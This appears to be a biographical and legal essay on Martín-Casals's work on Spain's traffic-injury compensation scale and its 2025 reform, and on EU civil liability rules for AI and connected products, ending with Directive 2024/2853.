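Martín-Casals defended the scheme at the Girona bar association in October 2025. In *La reforma del barem 2015*, Martín-Casals (2025) said that the 2015 scale was a new system rather than an amendment of the old one, and that its unfamiliar concepts had caused fear and suspicion. He cited an assessment covering 2018 to 2020, which had found that the innovations caused no difficulties and that practice was generally sound, though some rules needed clarifying or improving. He concluded that, after almost ten years, the scale had worked "reasonably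 well".

Martín-Casals led the drafting of the scheme, so he is hardly a neutral judge of it. The agreement between representatives of victims and insurers to keep it is better evidence of its merits than his opinion.

### The follow-up commission

Act 35/2015 required a commission to monitor the scale and report within three years. The justice and economy ministries created it in October 2016 and named its members in a joint resolution (Ministerio de Justicia, 2017). Two members represented victims and two represented insurers. The others included a liability lawyer, an actuary, and Martín-Casals as professor of civil law. According to biographies of him, he chaired the commission's legal and evaluation groups.

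The report came out on 23 July 2020, about a year and a half late. The commission wanted to keep the scale, which it thought compensated people fairly, predictably and quickly, and helped them settle out of court. It also made fifty unanimous recommendations on legal, medical, procedural and economic points. Because they were unanimous, the recommendations include only what victims and insurers could both accept, which may be less than victims wanted.

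Some of the actuarial proposals took effect through a ministerial order in 2022. The rest had to wait for Act 5/2025, which parliament passed mainly to bring Spain into line with an EU directive on motor insurance. Martín-Casals called the five-year delay unnecessary. By his account, the new law adopts all fifty proposals and improves on some, but its preamble in the BOE refers only to those that needed a statute.

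### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The new rules on compensation apply to accidents after 26 July 2025, when most of the Act came into force. Several of them would matter to the woman with the damaged knee:

- **Mental harm.** Moderate post-traumatic stress used to be worth 3 to 5 points and is now worth 11 to 15. A new category of very severe depression carries 31 to 60.
- **Quality of life.** The old rules barred victims with six points or fewer from claiming for a mild loss of quality of life. There is now only a rebuttable presumption against them, and losing a single activity is enough. If her knee is worth four points and she can no longer dance, she can try to prove that loss.
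- **Earnings.** If she is 52 and can no longer do her own job, the law now assumes that she loses 70% of her earnings instead of 55%. Over the age of 55 the figure has risen from 75% to 90%.
- **Housework.** People who look after a home could claim only one month of lost earnings for a temporary injury that left at most three points of after-effects. Parliament removed that limit because it risked discriminating indirectly against women.

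The law also puts more pressure on insurers during negotiations, because an insurer that makes an offer without a final expert medical report cannot produce one later in court. Each claimant who loses two or more close relatives in the same accident now receives an extra 25%.

The main change for 2026 is that, since 1 January, the amounts have followed consumer prices instead of the index for raising state pensions. This is the source of the 2.9% in the example. Act 5/2025 also made insurance compulsory for electric scooters and similar light vehicles from 2 January 2026 and tasked the follow-up commission with proposing detailed rules for this insurance.

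The 2025 changes do not look very expensive. Martín-Casals cited an actuarial study, based on data from more than 85% of the sector, that projected they would raise costs by 3.23%. He described the changes as a second step that included improvements that had been blocked in 2015 because of fear of the more innovative measures.

Spanish courts also use the scale as a guide in cases unrelated to traffic. For these cases, the Supreme Court held in two judgments of 2025 that courts should use the version in force when the claimant files the claim and adjust the sum to the date of payment. For a road accident, the starting point is the version in force on the day of the accident. Two people who suffer identical injuries in the same month can therefore fall under different versions if one was injured in a road accident and the other in a fall on a staircase.

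## Liability for artificial intelligence and the Commission's expert group

Martín-Casals's work on artificial intelligence began with causation. On 13 April 2018 he spoke in Münster about causation in the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices that exchange data online. His talk is listed in the programme for *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy, 2018), an event that a European Commission official helped to organise. The Commission's call for experts on liability and new technologies was open at the time.

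Martín-Casals was not a member of the New Technologies Formation, the part of the resulting Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies that dealt with AI. The annex to the group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), lists the formation's sixteen members, including Bernhard Koch, with whom he coordinates the European Group on Tort Law, and, from Spain, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell. Four of the sixteen wrote alongside him in the colloquium's book, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019). The report cites his 2004 study with Ulrich Magnus on victims who contribute to their own harm, as well as several articles of the Principles.

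### Causation between connected devices

If software is driving the van that hits the woman on the crossing and brakes too late, the cause could be a faulty sensor, a missed update, bad map data or a lost connection, and a different company may be responsible for each. In *An Approach to Some EU Initiatives on the Regulation of Liability*, Martín-Casals (2022) described a harder case, in which two self-driving cars collide because they failed to exchange data, although each car's system was flawless on its own. It may then be impossible to identify a company that did anything wrong.

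His contribution to the colloquium's book, *Causation and Scope of Liability in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019), divides this problem into parts, one of which is the difference between general and specific causation. An engineer may be able to show that a delayed sensor reading can make a van brake late (general causation), but not that it made this van brake late (specific causation). The victim normally has to prove specific causation.

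Courts must also determine the scope of liability. If a hacker gets in through a weak password and steers a van into a woman, the software company's carelessness is one cause of her injury, but a court still has to decide whether the company should pay for what the hacker did. That depends partly on whether the attack was foreseeable, which is harder to judge for a system that keeps learning and connects to devices its maker has never seen.

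The chapter also compares all-or-nothing rules with proportional liability, the approach of article 3:103 of the Principles. Martín-Casals sat on the committee that settled that article, but he doesn't seem to favour proportional liability everywhere. Infantino and Zervogianni (2017), reviewing his earlier book on uncertain causation, described him as sceptical that a continental legal system could introduce such a rule. His chapter in that book was about mass claims in Spain.

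### Solidary liability for a connected system

The expert group chose a different answer for some connected products. Suppose the fish farm loses its €100,000 of stock because its oxygen system fails overnight. Company A made the sensors and company B the control software, and they market the two together. One component failed in a way that would make its supplier liable, but nobody can tell which. As with the two factories, there is a 70% chance that it was A's and a 30% chance that it was B's.

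Under article 3:103, the farm would again receive only €30,000 if A were bankrupt. Under the expert group's Key Finding 29, A and B would be solidarily liable because they cooperate in supplying a "commercial and technological unit". The farm could collect all €100,000 from B, and B would have to pursue A for A's share.

To decide whether there is a unit, a court would look at joint marketing, technical interdependence and how specific or exclusive the combination is. Two factories that happen to pollute the same river do not form a unit. An internet provider usually does not form one with the makers of a smart alarm either, since the alarm would work with any provider's connection.

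The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies accepted that proportional liability is fairer when everyone involved is considered, but objected that it leaves the victim with the risk of insolvency. It also feared that companies would split a product into separate components to obscure who was responsible. Companies that work together can agree in advance how to divide the cost of accidents, and the fish farm has no say in that agreement. This argument is good when the companies are of similar size, but weaker if B is a small developer that had to accept A's terms, because B could then owe €100,000 for a failure that was probably A's.

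Martín-Casals applied the idea to product liability too, where he thought it could be enough to prove that the unit as a whole was defective or caused the damage. He also wanted EU law to deal with the claims that the companies might then have against each other. In Spain and France, but not in Germany, a claimant who interrupts the time limit against one solidary debtor also interrupts it against the others. The Spanish rule makes sense for people who took out a loan together, but companies whose products injure the same person may never have heard of each other.

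### The Parliament's €2 million limit

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI and supplied a full draft. Under the draft, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable. Operators of other systems would be presumed at fault unless they proved, for example, that they had chosen, monitored and updated the system carefully. "Operators" meant both those who used and benefited from a system and those who provided the data and support that kept it running.

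Martín-Casals thought the draft was hasty. A system counted as high-risk only if it was listed in an annex, and the annex was empty. He doubted that one strict liability rule could suit every activity that uses AI. He also took up a criticism by Gerhard Wagner of Humboldt University in Berlin, who argued that strict liability for backend operators would create a second kind of product liability that didn't require proof of a defect.

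He objected most strongly to the amounts. The draft limited compensation for death and injury to €2 million per accident, however many people were hurt. If a driverless bus injured ten people, each with losses of €500,000, the limit would cover 40% of the €5 million total, and each victim would receive €200,000.

Martín-Casals compared the draft's limits with the sums in motor insurance law, which are larger and also work differently:

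| | What the figure is | Death and injury | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft | Maximum liability per accident | €2 million | €1 million |
| EU motor insurance directive | Minimum insurance | €1.3 million per victim, €6.45 million per accident | €1.3 million |
| Spanish motor insurance | Compulsory insurance per accident | €70 million | €15 million |

The motor figures are the minimum insurance that EU law requires. A driver can owe more than the insurance covers, and a country can require more insurance, as Spain does. The Parliament's figure capped what the victims could recover under the regulation. If an ordinary bus had injured the same ten people in Spain, the compulsory insurance would have covered their losses in full. Martín-Casals called such differences preposterous.

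One argument for a limit is that it makes the risk easier to insure. As the expert group pointed out, insurers may refuse to cover a new technology because they have no record of past accidents from which to set a price. If the law also makes insurance compulsory, nobody can use the technology. Martín-Casals accepted limits in principle and objected only to limits this low, and his comparison with cars supports him on that point. But insurers have a century of experience with cars, which they lack with AI.

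The draft also left out non-pecuniary loss from death and injury. Martín-Casals considered this unacceptable, because European legal systems now generally compensate it and it is often the largest part of the compensation for people with low incomes. In the example of the Spanish scale, the parents and brother of the woman who was killed claimed almost entirely for bereavement, so under the draft they would have received little beyond the cost of the funeral.

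He had a similar objection to the rule on lost support, which covered only people the victim had a legal duty to maintain. An unmarried partner who depended on the victim's income could have received nothing. He did praise the express right to compensation for children conceived but not yet born when the victim died.

### Adapting the 1985 Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Its drafters had in mind physical products that are finished when they leave the factory. AI systems depend on updates and data that arrive after the sale, so Martín-Casals proposed changes to most of the Directive's central concepts.

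The 1985 directive covers movable goods and electricity. Software built into a machine probably counts as part of the machine, but software sold on its own appears not to be covered. Martín-Casals wanted the definition of a product to include digital content and services that a product needs in order to work, whether the producer installed them before or after the sale. A carmaker would then be liable for a defective navigation service even if another company supplied it. He left open whether data alone should count as a product. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, opposed including it, and the EU's Court of Justice had held in 2021 that a newspaper with wrong health advice was not a defective product.

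Under the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court takes account of when the producer put it into circulation. Martín-Casals thought that if the producer keeps updating the product, it is wrong to fix the assessment at that date. He proposed considering what safety the public could expect when the accident happened.

The Directive also lets producers escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product into circulation. For AI systems, Martín-Casals wanted this defence to depend on the time of the last update. It isn't obvious how his two proposals fit together. If a van received its last update in 2024 and hits someone in 2026, the first proposal would apply the expectations of 2026. But the producer could reply that the van was not defective at its last update by the standards of 2024.

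Martín-Casals took several of his ideas about proof from the expert group. If a producer failed to build in a log of what the system did, or refused to hand it over, the court would presume whatever the log should have shown. If a company broke a safety rule and the harm was of the kind the rule exists to prevent, the company would have to disprove the defect or the causal link. A pedestrian hit by a van on a crossing would not have to hire an engineer to search the van's software for an error that perhaps only the manufacturer's staff could find.

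Industry was much less convinced that victims needed this help. In the Commission's consultation of 2021–22, about 95% of consumer groups, other non-governmental organisations and citizens thought it was difficult to prove defects and causation when products were technically complex, compared with 38% of business respondents. Companies argued that courts could already ease the burden of proof under national law, and some feared that having to disclose technical information would put their intellectual property at risk.

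Martín-Casals was more cautious than the expert group about the "development risks" defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The experts wanted to abolish it for the technologies they were considering. He called its future arguable and noted that it could stay optional for each country, become compulsory or disappear.

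### The Commission's two proposals

The Commission published two proposals in September 2022. One would replace the 1985 Directive, and the other, the AI Liability Directive, would help people who had to prove fault under national law. Martín Casals compared them in *Las propuestas de la Unión Europea para regular la responsabilidad civil* (2023), a paper he had first given at the Barcelona bar association.

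| | AI Liability Directive | Product liability proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the claim | Fault, under national law | Defect, under EU law |
| Covers | AI systems | All products, including software |
| Possible defendants | Anyone at fault, including users | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain |
| Harm | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, damage to property and data |
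| Causal link presumed | From fault to the AI's output | From defect to harm |

Under the AI Liability Directive, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a system suspected of causing harm. Even someone who had not yet sued could ask for this if they had enough evidence to make their claim plausible. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise.

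These disclosure orders were available only for high-risk systems. Martín-Casals found the restriction puzzling at first, because complex AI is hard to investigate whether or not it is dangerous. He attributed the restriction to the draft EU AI Act, which required documentation and logs only for high-risk systems but gave injured people no right to see them. An order to disclose records works best where the law already requires a company to keep them, and it gives the company another reason to keep them properly.

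The presumption of causation was narrower than its name suggests. Suppose the van's developer trained the software on poor data, the software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and she now has a damaged knee. The chain has two links, from the careless training to the failure to recognise her, and from that failure to the knee. Before the court could presume the first link, three conditions had to be met:

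- The developer was at fault, in breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the software's output.
- The woman had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused her injury.

The third condition still required her to prove the second link herself. If her knee was already worn before the accident, the presumption would not help her show that the van caused the damage. It would spare her from explaining the first link, how the training data had affected the software, which is probably the hardest part for her to prove. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the first link excessively difficult to prove.

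Martín-Casals warned against reading "reasonably likely" as a form of proportional liability. If the court presumed the causal link and the developer could not disprove it, the court would not reduce the claimant's compensation to reflect how likely the link was.

He considered the presumption in the product liability proposal much more powerful. It would apply to every product, including software and ladders. Once a claimant had proved a defect, and the harm was of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court would presume that the defect had caused it. In the terms of his 2019 chapter, proof of general causation would be enough to presume specific causation.

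He also criticized other parts of the proposal. It allowed disclosure orders only for people who had already sued, so a victim would have to sue before finding out whether the claim was worth bringing. It did not specify whether a company that had paid the victim could use the same presumptions against the other liable companies. It also protected only natural persons, so a Spanish homeowners' association, which counts as a consumer under national law, would lose the protection it had.

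Insurers and consumer groups both disliked the two proposals. Karl Ortmann of the German insurers' association thought they went too far, and Frederico Oliveira da Silva of the European consumer organisation BEUC called the AI proposal an obstacle course for consumers. BEUC's complaint is stronger for fault claims, since a victim still had to establish fault before the presumption could help. Martín Casals was more positive, concluding that the two proposals were an important step and put Europe back at the head of rule-making in this field, with a good chance of influencing other parts of the world.

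### What became law

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. The product liability proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for Spain and the other member states to transpose it. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products, so a van sold in November 2026 could be under them for another ten years.

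The 2024 Directive treats software as a product and keeps the strong presumption of causation. Some of its differences from the 2022 proposal go in the direction that Martín-Casals wanted, although others had made similar criticisms:

- **Hidden injuries.** Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. The proposal extended this to fifteen years for injuries that take a long time to appear, which he said solved "absolutely nothing" for victims of asbestos. The limit is now 25 years. He would have preferred no limit at all for personal injury, and some asbestos cancers take longer than 25 years to develop.
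- **Development risks.** The proposal would have made this defence compulsory everywhere. He expected resistance from countries that had excluded it, such as Spain, which had done so for certain products. Member states may now keep such exclusions.
- **Non-pecuniary loss.** He wanted the articles themselves to make clear that victims could claim for it under the Directive wherever national law compensates it, and they now do. Spain had misunderstood this point when it adopted the 1985 rules in 1994, and sent victims to general liability law for that part of their claim.

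The rule on disclosure still requires a victim to sue first, and claims between the companies that are liable still depend on national law.

The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive matters most for people with no physical injury. If a company's recruitment software rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, she has suffered no damage to her body, property or data, so the 2024 Directive does not help her. She depends on national law, including for any help in proving her case. Martín-Casals had warned in 2022 that the rules for claims like hers would differ between member states unless the EU legislated for them too.
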